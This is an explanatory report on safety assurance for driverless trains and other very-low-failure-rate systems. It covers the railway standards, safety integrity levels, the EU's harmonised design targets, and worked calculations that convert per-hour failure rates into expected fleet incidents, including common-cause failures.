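# Assurance standards for driverless trains and other autonomous systems with very low failure rates

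## Background: unsafe failures, automated trains and the standards that govern them

Safety assurance for driverless trains means showing, before a train carries passengers without a driver, that its equipment will fail dangerously no more often than a stated rate. Engineers do similar work for aircraft and self-driving cars, but railways have the most developed standards for it and the longest experience of running without drivers. The stated rates are very low. A strict requirement may allow a single function, such as keeping a train within its speed limit, one unsafe failure in 10^9 operating hours. An unsafe failure, which railway engineers also call a wrong-side failure, leaves the system in a dangerous state instead of a safe one such as stopped.

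A year has 8,760 hours, so one unit running continuously would need about 114,000 years to accumulate 10^9 hours, and a thousand units running side by side would need about 114 years. No trial before opening day can measure such a rate, so whoever signs off on the figure has to argue for it from other evidence, such as component data, design analysis and records of how the engineers wrote and checked the software.

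### From fault to accident

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures, hazards and accidents. The 2024 draft of the signalling standard EN 50129, *Railway Application*, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that could lead to an error, and a failure as an event in which an item loses the ability to perform as required. It defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to an accident, and an accident as an unintended event that results in harm. The draft comes from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, which publishes the main railway safety standards.

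A transistor in a train's door controller can stick in the position that means "closed", which is a fault. The fault has no effect until a door stays open at a station and the controller reports it shut, which is a failure. The train can then pull away with the door open (the hazard), and a passenger can fall out (the accident). If the transistor sticks in the other position, the controller reports a shut door as open and the train stays at the platform, which delays passengers but injures no one. Designers of fail-safe equipment try to make failures happen in this second way. In electronics, that usually means detecting the fault and then forcing the safe state, a step that CENELEC calls negation. Detection and negation both take time, and the train is exposed to the hazard until they finish.

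What counts as the hazard depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. EN 50126-2, the safety part of CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), gives the example of a driver who brakes late or not at all. At the level of the train, the hazard is a braking distance that is too long. At the level of the whole railway, the long braking distance is only a cause, and the hazard is a train that has passed a signal at danger and entered another train's route. The accident is a collision, which safety equipment may still prevent by ordering an emergency brake. Such equipment is a barrier, meaning anything outside a function that can keep that function's failure from becoming an accident.

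A rate of one in 10^9 hours therefore means little unless the event is specified. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest frequency at which a hazard is allowed to occur. The tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR) is the highest rate of unsafe failure allowed for one function, and engineers derive it from the THR. Neither is an accident rate, because the same hazard can lead to different accidents or to none. For example, a train that moves when it should not may hit another train, or it may throw someone to the ground at a platform.

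### Random and systematic failures

A random failure comes from wear or physical stress in hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular relay or memory chip will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the thousands of similar parts that have already failed. They can then calculate the rate for a circuit built from such parts.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or training data, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. Suppose a speed monitor's specification omits the possibility that a train can roll backwards on a gradient. Every monitor in the fleet has the mistake from its first day, but it shows only when a train rolls back. How often that happens depends on the route and how staff operate it. One could in principle estimate a rate for the failure, but before service nobody knows that the mistake is there.

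Duplication protects well against random failures but badly against systematic ones. Two computers can compare their results and stop the train when the results differ, but if both run the same faulty program, their results match and the error goes undetected. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent channels together. CENELEC names diversity as the defence, which means achieving the same objective in two or more different ways.

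Under the software standard EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), all software faults are systematic, while hardware faults can be random or systematic. CENELEC also concedes that there is no known way to prove that a reasonably complex safety program has no faults, especially specification and design faults. Mathematical proof can usefully show that a program meets its specification, but if the specification omits the possibility of a train rolling backwards, the proof will not cover it either.

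### What a driver does

Railways grade automation by who drives the train. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025) describes the four grades of automation (GoA). ATO stands for automatic train operation, and the study was written for Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership.

At GoA 1 a driver drives by hand, backed by automatic train protection (ATP), an independent system that stops a train from exceeding its permitted speed or passing the end of its authorised movement. At GoA 2 the train drives and stops itself, but a driver in the cab starts it, checks that the track ahead is clear and takes over when something goes wrong. GoA 3 trains have no driver but carry an attendant, who may work the doors and can take control in an emergency. GoA 4 trains need no staff on board.

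The large step for safety is from GoA 2 to GoA 3. Accelerating and braking are already automatic by then, so the driver mostly contributes attention, which is hard to specify because much of it goes unnoticed. For example, a driver who sounds the horn can hear whether it worked. Without a driver, some other function has to report whether the horn sounded, and Foreste and colleagues assume that this function fails less than once in 10^6 hours. They also record a daily horn test, which automatic monitoring or a microphone might replace. They leave coupling, uncoupling, and the handling of emergencies and safety messages to and from passengers as an open point, because the specification they worked from did not describe how those operations would run.

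ATP does not fill this gap. It supervises a train's speed and how far it may travel, but has no information about obstacles such as a car stuck on a level crossing. Foreste and colleagues assume that driverless main-line trains will run only under the European Train Control System, Europe's common signalling and train protection system, in Full Supervision or On Sight mode. In On Sight mode, a train may enter track that another train or an obstacle already occupies, so a person or a system must watch the track ahead.

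### Fenced metros and open main lines

Automated metros have little need to detect obstacles, because tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors keep people and objects off the track, and the signalling system locates the other trains. Lille's metro has carried passengers without drivers since 1983. Open main lines, by contrast, have level crossings, fallen trees, animals, trespassers and track workers. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) argues that GoA 4 spread where the infrastructure was closed and controlled, and that it has been hard to extend to main lines because the perception and assurance problems there are fundamentally different.

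British drivers' handbooks assume that a driver can see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, or 55 metres per second, that means 220 to 440 metres. H and colleagues photographed green signals from 400 metres with high-resolution cameras, but an image-recognition model based on OSDaR23, a public railway dataset, produced no valid detections. This was a minimal check, and the dataset has lower-resolution images and emphasises obstacles and track, so the result is better evidence of a shortage of suitable training data than of any limit on machine vision.

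A train may also detect an obstacle too late to stop. A train travelling at 55 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 1,500 metres to stop (v²/2a). If it begins to brake 400 metres from an obstacle, it reaches the obstacle at about 47 m/s. The same limit applies to a train with a human driver. An obstacle detector on a fast line can therefore be useful even though it cannot prevent every collision, and anyone setting a target for it has to decide which collisions it should prevent.

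### Safety integrity levels

A failure rate alone is of little use to a software team, so the team works to a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function. Each grade corresponds to a band of failure rates, and there is a further category, Basic Integrity, below SIL 1. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, reproduce the bands for SIL 1 to 4 in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They label the rate a THR "per hour and per function", which this report calls a TFFR. The limit for Basic Integrity comes from CENELEC's draft, and the last column is a simple conversion.

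| Level | Tolerable unsafe failures per hour (TFFR) | Continuous running of one unit per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | from 10^-9 up to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10^-8 up to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10^-7 up to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | from 10^-6 up to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10^-5 or higher | 11 years or less |

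SIL 4 covers a range of failure rates, and one failure in 10^9 hours is the strict end of that range. A function at the lax end may fail almost ten times as often. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years, which is right only near the strict end.

SILs are also assigned to individual functions rather than whole trains. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes, and speed-profile control are both SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3, according to a 2001 paper by Peter Wigger cited by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. EN 50126-2 does not permit SILs for non-electronic items, so a brake disc has none, even if safety depends on it.

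The level strongly affects development time and cost, and removing the driver can raise the level. Designers of the European system that Foreste and colleagues analysed had assumed that the module driving the train needed only Basic Integrity, partly to keep it compatible with GoA 2. For GoA 3 and 4, the analysts could not conclude that this was enough, and they made it a priority for discussion with the designers.

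The rates in the table cover only random failures. The standards control systematic failures by prescribing how engineers must specify, design, review and test, how independent the checkers must be, and which techniques the team must use at each level. EN 50716 requires the same techniques for SIL 2 software as for SIL 1, and the same for SIL 4 as for SIL 3, although the tolerable rate falls by a factor of ten between SIL 3 and SIL 4. This would be hard to explain if the rate were meant to cover software mistakes.

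A supplier who claims SIL 4 therefore presents both a calculation that random hardware failures will stay below the TFFR and a record that the team followed the prescribed process. Neither includes a figure for the mistakes that the process missed. The standards committees paired levels with rates by judging how much rigour is proportionate to a risk. No one has shown by measurement that SIL 4 methods yield software that fails once in 10^9 hours.

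The calculation leaves out systematic failures, which matters more for obstacle detection than for interlocking. Engineers can write out the rules of an interlocking more or less in full, but a camera system that has to recognise a person on the track can miss one because of fog, an unusual posture or a gap in its training data, even when every component is working. Such systematic failures probably make up a much larger part of the failure rate for obstacle detection than the failures the calculation includes.

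### The standards in force

The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and several industries have their own versions of it. Nearly all of CENELEC's railway standards are titled *Railway Applications*, so engineers tell them apart by number. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, confirms that signalling equipment that complies with EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 needs no further evaluation against EN 61508, the European text of the general standard.

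| Sector | Standard | Edition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | IEC 61508 | 2010 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems |
| Rail | EN 50126-1 | 2017, amended 2024 | Process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a system's life |
| Rail | EN 50126-2 | 2017, amended 2024 | Deriving safety requirements, dividing them among subsystems, assigning SILs |
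| Rail | EN 50129 | 2026 | Development and acceptance of safety-related signalling electronics |
| Rail | EN 50716 | 2023 | Software for signalling and rolling stock; successor to EN 50128 |
| Rail | IEC 62267 | 2009 | Safety requirements for automated urban lines |
| Rail | IEC 62290 | 2014 to 2019, in parts | Control systems for urban lines, including the grades of automation |
| Aviation | SAE ARP4754B | 2023 | Development of aircraft and their systems |
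| Aviation | SAE ARP4761A | 2023 | Methods of safety assessment |
| Aviation | RTCA DO-178C | 2011 | Airborne software |
| Road | ISO 26262 | 2018 | Hazards from malfunctions in vehicle electronics |
| Road | ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards from the limits of a function that is working as designed |
| Road | UL 4600 | 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles |

The EN dates are current to the second half of 2026. The table gives the editions of the IEC, aviation and road standards in use in 2025, and later editions may have replaced some of them. ISO 21448 covers the case where a camera misses a person although all its parts work. Railway engineers have to treat this as a systematic failure of specification or design.

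The EN 50126 texts set no targets for particular railways. Part 1, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), and part 2 both expressly exclude target figures and approval procedures. Targets come from other sources, such as the criteria in the EU's common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (the CSM-RA). Under part 2, the railway operator is mainly responsible for assessing the risk, and the supplier for controlling the hazards within its own system. The supplier then sets out its evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

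Several of these standards changed recently, so a project begun a few years ago may properly be working to an older edition. In 2024, CENELEC amended both part 1 of EN 50126 (*Railway Applications*, 2024) and part 2. IEC 62278-2 (IEC, 2025) is an international standard whose scope closely follows that of part 2. EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and the rolling-stock software standard EN 50657, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. EN 50716 applies mainly to new developments and major modifications, so a lot of software written to EN 50128 will stay in service.

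The changeover for EN 50129 is slower. The 2026 edition adds material on cybersecurity, development tools and qualification tests, and national bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. Estonia withdrew the previous edition, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2018), in June 2026. Equipment that conforms to the 2018 edition is still presumed to comply with EU interoperability law until the EU amends its official list. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716, would clarify the provisions on machine learning without changing the technical requirements.

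## Converting a failure rate into expected incidents

A tolerable rate usually refers to one function on one train for one hour. Operators and regulators also need to know how many unsafe failures a whole fleet may have over its working life, and a few multiplications convert one figure into the other. The expected number of events, μ, is the rate times the exposure:

μ = λ × T

Here λ is the rate of unsafe failure per operating hour, and T is the number of hours the function runs, added up over every unit that has it. The chance of at least one event is

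P = 1 − e^(−μ)

where e is about 2.718. To see why, cut the exposure into very short intervals of length Δt. Each has a small chance λΔt of containing a failure, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λΔt)^(T/Δt), which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals shrink. When μ is small, it nearly equals the chance: 0.01 expected events means a 1% chance of at least one. For larger values the two differ. One expected event means a 63% chance, and 3.6 expected events is not a probability at all.

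Both formulas assume a constant failure rate. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, Schäbe (2025) explains that analysts choose this model for dangerous events because they are rare, but that real hardware fails more often when it is new and when it wears out. Manufacturers can remove early failures by running equipment before delivery (burn-in), and operators can replace parts before they age. Schäbe found that EN 50126 and EN 50129 do not mention burn-in or deal with ageing, so anyone who uses the formulas must check for both separately.

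### A fleet of 100 trains

A fleet of 100 trains that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 600,000 train-hours annually. If one function on each train fails unsafely at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the expected number of unsafe failures across the fleet is 0.0006 a year. But a train depends on more than one such function. With 20 per train and a service life of 30 years, the exposure is 360 million function-hours and the expected number is 0.36, which means a 30% chance of at least one unsafe failure. At 10^-8 per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, the expected number is 3.6.

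| Exposure of the 100-train fleet | Expected failures at 10^-9 per hour | Chance of at least one | Expected failures at 10^-8 per hour | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 function, 1 year | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 1 function, 30 years | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0.18 | 16% |
| 20 functions, 1 year | 0.012 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 20 functions, 30 years | 0.36 | 30% | 3.6 | 97% |

The table gives what the requirement permits, and not a forecast, because a supplier's hardware may do better.

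The figure of one failure every 100,000 years that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give for SIL 4 applies to one function in one unit that runs continuously, not to a whole railway. With 20 functions, the average interval between unsafe failures in the example fleet is 83 years at 10^-9 per hour and 8.3 years at 10^-8. The first failure could still come early, because at a constant rate a failure is as likely in the first year of service as in the thirtieth.

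European aviation rules define how rare a failure must be both for a single aeroplane and for all aeroplanes of its type. In the definitions reproduced by Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, an "extremely remote" failure condition is not expected in the life of a single aeroplane but may occur a few times across the type. An "extremely improbable" one should not occur in the life of the whole type. In guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the first term covers roughly 10^-9 to 10^-7 per flight hour and the second 10^-9 or less. If a type has 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, a rate of 10^-7 per flight hour gives 0.006 expected occurrences for each aeroplane and 6 for the type. A rate of 10^-9 gives 0.06 for the type.

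The number of functions matters as much as the size of the fleet. Aviation's figure of 10^-9 came from such a count. According to the FAA, British regulators in the Concorde era wanted the combined rate of catastrophic system failures to stay below 10^-7 per flight hour. Adding up every system was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such failure conditions and allowed each of them 10^-9. *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, describes the number 100 as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total failure rate.

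Trackside equipment needs a separate count. The Australian firm Acmena gives an example in which one hazard is allowed to occur at most 5×10^-8 times an hour across a whole signalling system. The system has 70 relevant units, 60 of them axle counters, so each unit can contribute at most 7.14×10^-10 per hour. If every unit only just met 10^-9, the strict end of SIL 4, the total would be 7×10^-8 and the system would miss its target. Exposure also doesn't depend on the number of trains, because signalling that is always on runs 8,760 hours a year.

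### Failures per demand

Some functions act only on particular occasions, or demands, such as a station stop. Engineers then start from the probability of unsafe failure per demand, p, and multiply it by the number of demands per hour, d:

λ = p × d

If each train in the example fleet makes 20 stops an hour, the fleet makes 12 million stops a year. An unsafe door failure probability of 10^-7 per stop means an average of 1.2 failures a year. The hourly rate per train is 2×10^-6, which falls in the SIL 1 band, although someone who mistook 10^-7 for an hourly rate would put the function in SIL 2. To match 10^-9 per hour, the failure probability would have to be no more than 5×10^-11 per stop, or one failure in 20 billion stops.

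The term "demand" also needs a definition. If the 10^-7 applied to each door, and a train opened 24 doors at every stop, the fleet would have about 29 unsafe door failures a year instead of 1.2.

Obstacles come much less often than station stops. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, assume that a driverless freight train meets an obstacle, or conditions such as dense fog that degrade its sensor data, twice in 24 hours. Their detection module has two channels. If each misses 4% of obstacles and the channels err independently, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. At 2/24 demands per hour, that makes 1.3×10^-4 unsafe failures per hour. (The paper prints about 6×10^-5, which is a slip in the multiplication.)

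Gleirscher and colleagues then combine three such modules and brake the train whenever the modules disagree. The system misses an obstacle only if all three modules miss it, so the rate falls to (2/24) × 0.0016³, or 3.4×10^-10 per hour. A fleet running 600,000 train-hours a year would have 80 missed demands a year with one module per train and 0.0002 with three. But cubing 0.0016 is valid only if the modules miss obstacles independently. If one miss in a hundred affected all three modules, the rate would be about 1.3×10^-6 per hour, and the fleet would have 0.8 missed demands a year.

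An hourly failure rate can also make a rarely used function look safer than it is. An intercity train that stops once every two hours, with the same doors as the example fleet, has an unsafe door failure rate of 5×10^-8 per hour. This is one-fortieth of the fleet's rate, although the risk at each stop is the same.

The FAA normally has applicants convert a failure probability per flight to an hourly figure by dividing it by the average flight length in hours. If the failure matters only in one phase, such as landing, they divide by one hour instead. A failure probability of 10^-8 per landing then counts as 10^-8 per hour even on a ten-hour flight, where plain averaging would give 10^-9. The railway standards set their targets per hour, so a railway engineer who wants the same protection against averaging can set a limit per stop as well.

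Mixing units can make a design look safer or less safe than it is. In one of the FAA's worked examples, the probabilities of seven combinations of failures add up to 2.2×10^-9 for a 2.5-hour flight. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.9×10^-9 per flight hour, just inside the limit of 10^-9. Without that division, the design would seem to exceed the limit more than twofold.

The opposite mistake, reading a per-step probability as an hourly rate, is more dangerous. Computer models of a system often advance in short time steps, and *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) uses steps of 10 milliseconds, or 360,000 per hour. A component that fails at 10^-2 per hour then has a failure probability of 2.8×10^-8 per step. Someone who took that for an hourly rate would place the component in the SIL 3 band, even though it fails about once in 100 hours.

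*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes two meanings of "probability of failure on demand." The usual model for software is a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same probability of failure. The average probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508 mainly concerns hardware that may have failed unnoticed before the demand. If such hardware fails at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every τ hours, that probability is about λτ/2. A relay that fails at 10^-6 per hour and is tested every 1,000 hours will be out of action for about one demand in 2,000. More frequent tests reduce this figure, but not the risk from a software mistake that the tests never trigger.

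IEC 61508 also has an hourly measure, the "probability of failure per hour". *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) objects that the edition then in force called it a probability but in places treated it as a frequency. The distinction makes no practical difference for a single hour at 10^-9, but it can over long periods, because equipment that has failed and awaits repair cannot fail again. The longer the failure goes unnoticed, the lower the equipment's average failure frequency. Treating the measure as a frequency therefore has the absurd result that an engineer could sometimes claim a better SIL by testing the equipment less often.

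### From unsafe failures to accidents

Most unsafe failures harm nobody. If s is the share that lead to an accident, then

expected accidents = μ × s

Suppose one in 50 unsafe door failures injures someone. The example fleet, with 1.2 such failures a year, would then average 0.024 accidents a year, or 0.72 over 30 years, which gives a 51% chance of at least one accident in that period. The share of failures that cause injury depends on the hazard and on circumstances such as crowding. Railways can estimate it from service records if they count unsafe events as well as accidents.

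The share s also depends on barriers outside the system. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022), in its guide to the EU's design targets for technical systems, describes how engineers can take these barriers into account when a failure does not lead directly to an accident. Engineers should count each barrier only once, so if the hazard rate they start from already reflects a barrier, they have to leave that barrier out of s.

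### Doubt about the rate

So far the rate has been a known quantity. Before service it is only a claim, and the claim may be wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a function fails at 10^-9 per hour but sees a 1% chance that the true rate is 10^-6, perhaps because of a specification mistake that the hardware calculation leaves out. The expected rate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

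0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour

This is eleven times the claimed rate, so the expected number of failures over 30 years for one function in the example fleet rises from 0.018 to about 0.2.

About nine tenths of that total comes from the 1% chance of being wrong, so better components would barely reduce it. Improving the claimed rate tenfold, to 10^-10, would cut the expected number by only 8%, while halving the doubt would cut it by 45%. Even a doubt of one in a thousand doubles the expected number compared with having no doubt. The 1% is illustrative, but few people could honestly claim to be more than 99.9% sure that a new and complex function has no such mistake. Testing can reduce the doubt, although ruling out a rate of 10^-6 takes millions of hours without a failure.

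The chance of at least one failure rises much less, from 1.8% to 2.8%. The fleet will most likely have no failures, but if the true rate is 10^-6, it will have about 18, assuming nobody reacts. An operator who investigates the first failure and withdraws the equipment would prevent most of the others, so the harm from a wrong rate depends partly on how quickly the operator notices the problem.

With 20 functions, it also matters whether their failure rates could be wrong independently or together. The expected number of failures over 30 years is about 4.0 either way. If each function has a separate 1% chance of a failure rate a thousand times higher than claimed, the chance of at least one failure in that period is 43%. If all 20 come from the same supplier and share a single 1% chance, it is 31%, but in the bad case the fleet would have about 360 failures.

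Because component data are seldom precise, the FAA may accept a calculated failure rate up to about three times the limit for the rarest failure conditions. This is a sensible allowance for scatter in the data, but it does not cover a mistake that makes the rate a thousand times higher. Partly for that reason, the FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable.

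### When one fault strikes many trains

The formula for the chance of at least one event also assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one train does not make a failure on another more likely. Random hardware failures mostly satisfy this assumption, but software failures often do not, because every train runs the same program.

A systematic failure can look random because, as Schäbe points out, the outside influence that triggers the fault may occur at a random time. A probability model can work in that case, but some influences make it useless. For example, equipment that cannot withstand high voltage from the traction supply fails as soon as it is exposed, whatever its failure rate in the laboratory. According to Schäbe, nobody knows how to model systematic failures in general.

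Whether trains fail one at a time or together depends on the trigger. If a speed monitor fails when a train rolls backwards, trains will fail one at a time, as each happens to roll back. A fault triggered by the date or by a message sent to the whole fleet will affect every running train at once. In the example fleet, an average of about 68 of the 100 trains are running at any time. If the expected number of failures over 30 years is still 0.36, but they all come from a fleet-wide trigger, the expected number of triggers is 0.36 / 68, or about 0.005. The chance of any unsafe failure in 30 years then drops from 30% to about 0.5%, but if the trigger occurs, about 68 trains fail together.

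The expected number of failures is the same in these cases, and the chance of at least one failure is lower with the shared fault. Even so, 68 simultaneous failures are probably much worse for the people running the railway than 68 separate ones. Controllers who can deal with one train that has lost its speed supervision may be unable to deal with dozens, so a larger share of the failures is likely to become accidents.

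A trigger can also be specific to a place. A fault might appear whenever a train stops on a particular gradient. If trains arrive there every three minutes and the control room takes 15 minutes to halt the service, about five failures will occur. The size of the cluster depends on how fast the staff respond.

Under FAA guidance, failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, and applicants must consider errors in specification, design and maintenance that could link them. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so an applicant cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two computers that run the same program and present the product as their combined failure rate.

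The same care applies to service records. If 68 trains fail on one night because of one date error, dividing 68 by the fleet's 18 million train-hours over 30 years gives 3.8×10^-6 per hour, but that rate can't be used to predict failures on the following night. The failures will recur on the same kind of date unless the error is correctly repaired.

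## Setting the tolerable rate

The law partly determines how low a failure rate must be. On the EU's main lines, the starting point is the CSM-RA, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Whoever wants to change the railway, usually an operator, infrastructure manager or manufacturer, is the "proposer" and must justify the change. The CSM-RA does not apply to railways outside the scope of the EU's railway safety directive, and metros and trams can be among them.

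### Is the change significant?

If a change affects safety, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether it is significant. The regulation lists six criteria: the credible worst case if the system fails, the novelty of the change, its complexity, how hard it would be to monitor in service, how hard it would be to reverse, and the combined effect of recent changes that were not significant on their own. The last criterion makes it harder for a railway to remove the driver through a series of changes that are each treated as minor. For a significant change, the proposer must carry out a full risk assessment and have an independent assessment body check it. For any other change, a documented justification is enough.

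Removing the driver from a main-line train is clearly significant. A missed obstacle can cause a collision, the technology is new to open lines, and a fleet built without cabs cannot easily return to using drivers. Whether GoA 2 is significant is less clear, because railways such as the Hamburg S-Bahn already have approved installations.

Whether a borderline change counts as significant depends heavily on who is judging. In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, a paper from the EU Agency for Railways, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) suggest clearer guidance on significance but advise against numerical thresholds, which they think people would misapply. In June 2026 the committee of member states that deals with these rules backed a mandate for the agency to review the safety methods, according to the Swedish transport agency's report of the meeting, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén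 för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, 2026). The review is to include clearer definitions of significant and non-significant changes.

### Three ways to accept a hazard

The proposer then lists all reasonably foreseeable hazards. Those with a broadly acceptable risk need no further analysis, but the proposer must record and justify that classification. There are three acceptance principles for the others, and the assessment body may not dictate which one the proposer uses.

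A **code of practice** is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when applied correctly. It must be relevant to the hazard, and it must either be widely recognised in the railway sector or have a justification that the assessment body accepts. If the proposer follows such a code, the risk counts as acceptable. EU technical specifications can serve as codes of practice, as can national rules that a member state has formally notified.

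A **reference system** must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval in the country concerned. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. If the two differ, the proposer must show that the new system is at least as safe.

**Explicit risk estimation** covers the remaining hazards. The proposer estimates, in numbers, words or both, how often a hazard leads to harm and how severe the harm is, then compares the result with acceptance criteria from EU law or notified national rules.

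Assessments of driverless main-line trains mostly rely on explicit risk estimation. No code of practice covers running without a driver on an open line. A driverless metro has many of the same functions, but its fences and platform doors usually make its operating conditions too different for it to serve as a reference system. A conventional train runs on the right kind of track, but it is an awkward reference system because nobody has specified its driver's performance.

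A project chooses a method for each hazard separately, so it rarely needs explicit estimation for all of them. Metro doors may be similar enough to serve as a reference for main-line doors, Germany already has rules for detecting obstacles on level crossings, and European train control has its own safety requirements. Explicit estimation is then needed mainly for the work the driver used to do, such as watching the track.

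### The EU's design targets

The regulation gives two figures for explicit estimation. The original 2009 method had only the stricter one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added the other and renamed them "harmonised design targets", to distinguish accepting technical failures from accepting operational risk or the railway's overall risk.

| Type of accident | Definition | Design target |
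|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Typically affects a large number of people and results in multiple fatalities | At most 10^-9 failures per operating hour ("highly improbable") |
| Critical | Typically affects a very small number of people and results in at least one fatality | At most 10^-7 failures per operating hour ("improbable") |

Each target applies where a function's failure has "a credible potential to lead directly" to an accident of that type. The proposer does not have to reduce the associated risk further once the proposer has demonstrated the rate.

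People who quote the figures often leave out the conditions. "Directly" means that no additional failure has to occur. If another failure is needed, the proposer may use a less demanding target, provided it can demonstrate that barriers maintain the same level of safety. The choice between catastrophic and critical depends on the most credible unsafe consequence, not the worst imaginable one. If a door opens on a moving train, an analyst might expect one or two people to fall out and so choose 10^-7.

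The targets cover electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, but not purely mechanical parts or a country's railway as a whole. The regulation's definition of a technical system also excludes human operators and their actions, so the targets do not cover mistakes by a remote operator who takes over a driverless train.

Besides meeting the numerical target, the proposer must control systematic failures through safety and quality processes that match the target and follow recognised standards. It must also record the conditions for integrating the equipment safely into the railway and pass them to whoever is responsible for that integration.

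These figures are the strictest targets that anyone can require for mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's assessment if the conditions of use are the same and the acceptance criteria are equivalent. However, a member state can require a stricter target through a notified national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer can use a less demanding target for a specific hazard if it demonstrates that the existing level of safety will be maintained.

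In the SIL table, 10^-9 is the strict end of SIL 4 and 10^-7 is the strict end of SIL 2. The target is therefore a hundred times stricter, and the integrity level two higher, if an analyst expects a failure to kill many people rather than one. This makes it hard to set a target for an obstacle detector, because the same cameras and software may have to detect both trespassers and lorries on level crossings. Missing a trespasser would most likely kill one person, but missing a lorry could derail the train.

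Railways were unsure what the extended criteria would mean in practice while the EU was still preparing them. The Swiss and German national railways asked the consultancy EBP to try them out on two existing functions: cutting off a train's traction automatically and setting a route in an electronic interlocking. EBP's *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems* compares the functions' existing requirements with those that the new criteria would produce.

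The two figures have not changed since 2015. Michiels and Spanhoff propose keeping the assessment process that contains the figures but adding an explicit requirement, like the FAA's, to avoid single point failures, where one fault can lead to a major accident. If such a failure is unavoidable, the proposer would document it and control the risk. Britain has kept a version of the method since leaving the EU. The rail safety body RSSB plans to review its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) towards the end of 2026, after the release of an updated regulation.

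### Where 10^-9 comes from

Aviation derived its figure of 10^-9 from accident records. These showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, which gave the limit of 10^-7 per flight hour that they split among an assumed 100 failure conditions:

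10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

All three inputs are round numbers, so the result is best read as a sensible order of magnitude. If the calculation started from one accident in ten million hours, the same steps would give 10^-10.

None of the inputs relates to trains. The European Commission instead relied on checking that the railway targets would at least maintain the current level of railway safety. That check took much longer than expected, so the 2013 regulation still had only one figure. Meeting 10^-9 is also easier for trains than for aircraft, because a train can usually stop when its equipment detects a fault.

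### Other rules for acceptable risk

A fixed target per function is one way to define acceptable risk. European railways also use three others, which come from Germany, France and Britain.

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the age group that is least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. Its conventional figure is 2×10^-4 deaths per person per year, leaving out illness and congenital conditions. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, on the assumption that a person is exposed to about 20 such systems:

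2×10^-4 ÷ 20 = 10^-5 deaths per person per year

To turn this into a rate for trains, an analyst needs to know how long people spend on board and how likely they are to die in an accident. Suppose a regular passenger travels 500 hours a year and an accident kills one in five of those on the train. The highest acceptable accident rate is then

10^-5 ÷ (500 × 0.2) = 10^-7 per train-hour

If 20 functions could each cause such an accident directly, each may fail at 5×10^-9 per hour.

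The French rule is *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, but it can be worse on one hazard if it is better on another. Such trade-offs require a common scale for different kinds of harm. Acmena describes an Australian scale on which one death equals 10 serious injuries or 200 minor ones. On that scale, a driverless line that caused one more death but eleven fewer serious injuries would count as an improvement, though not everyone would agree.

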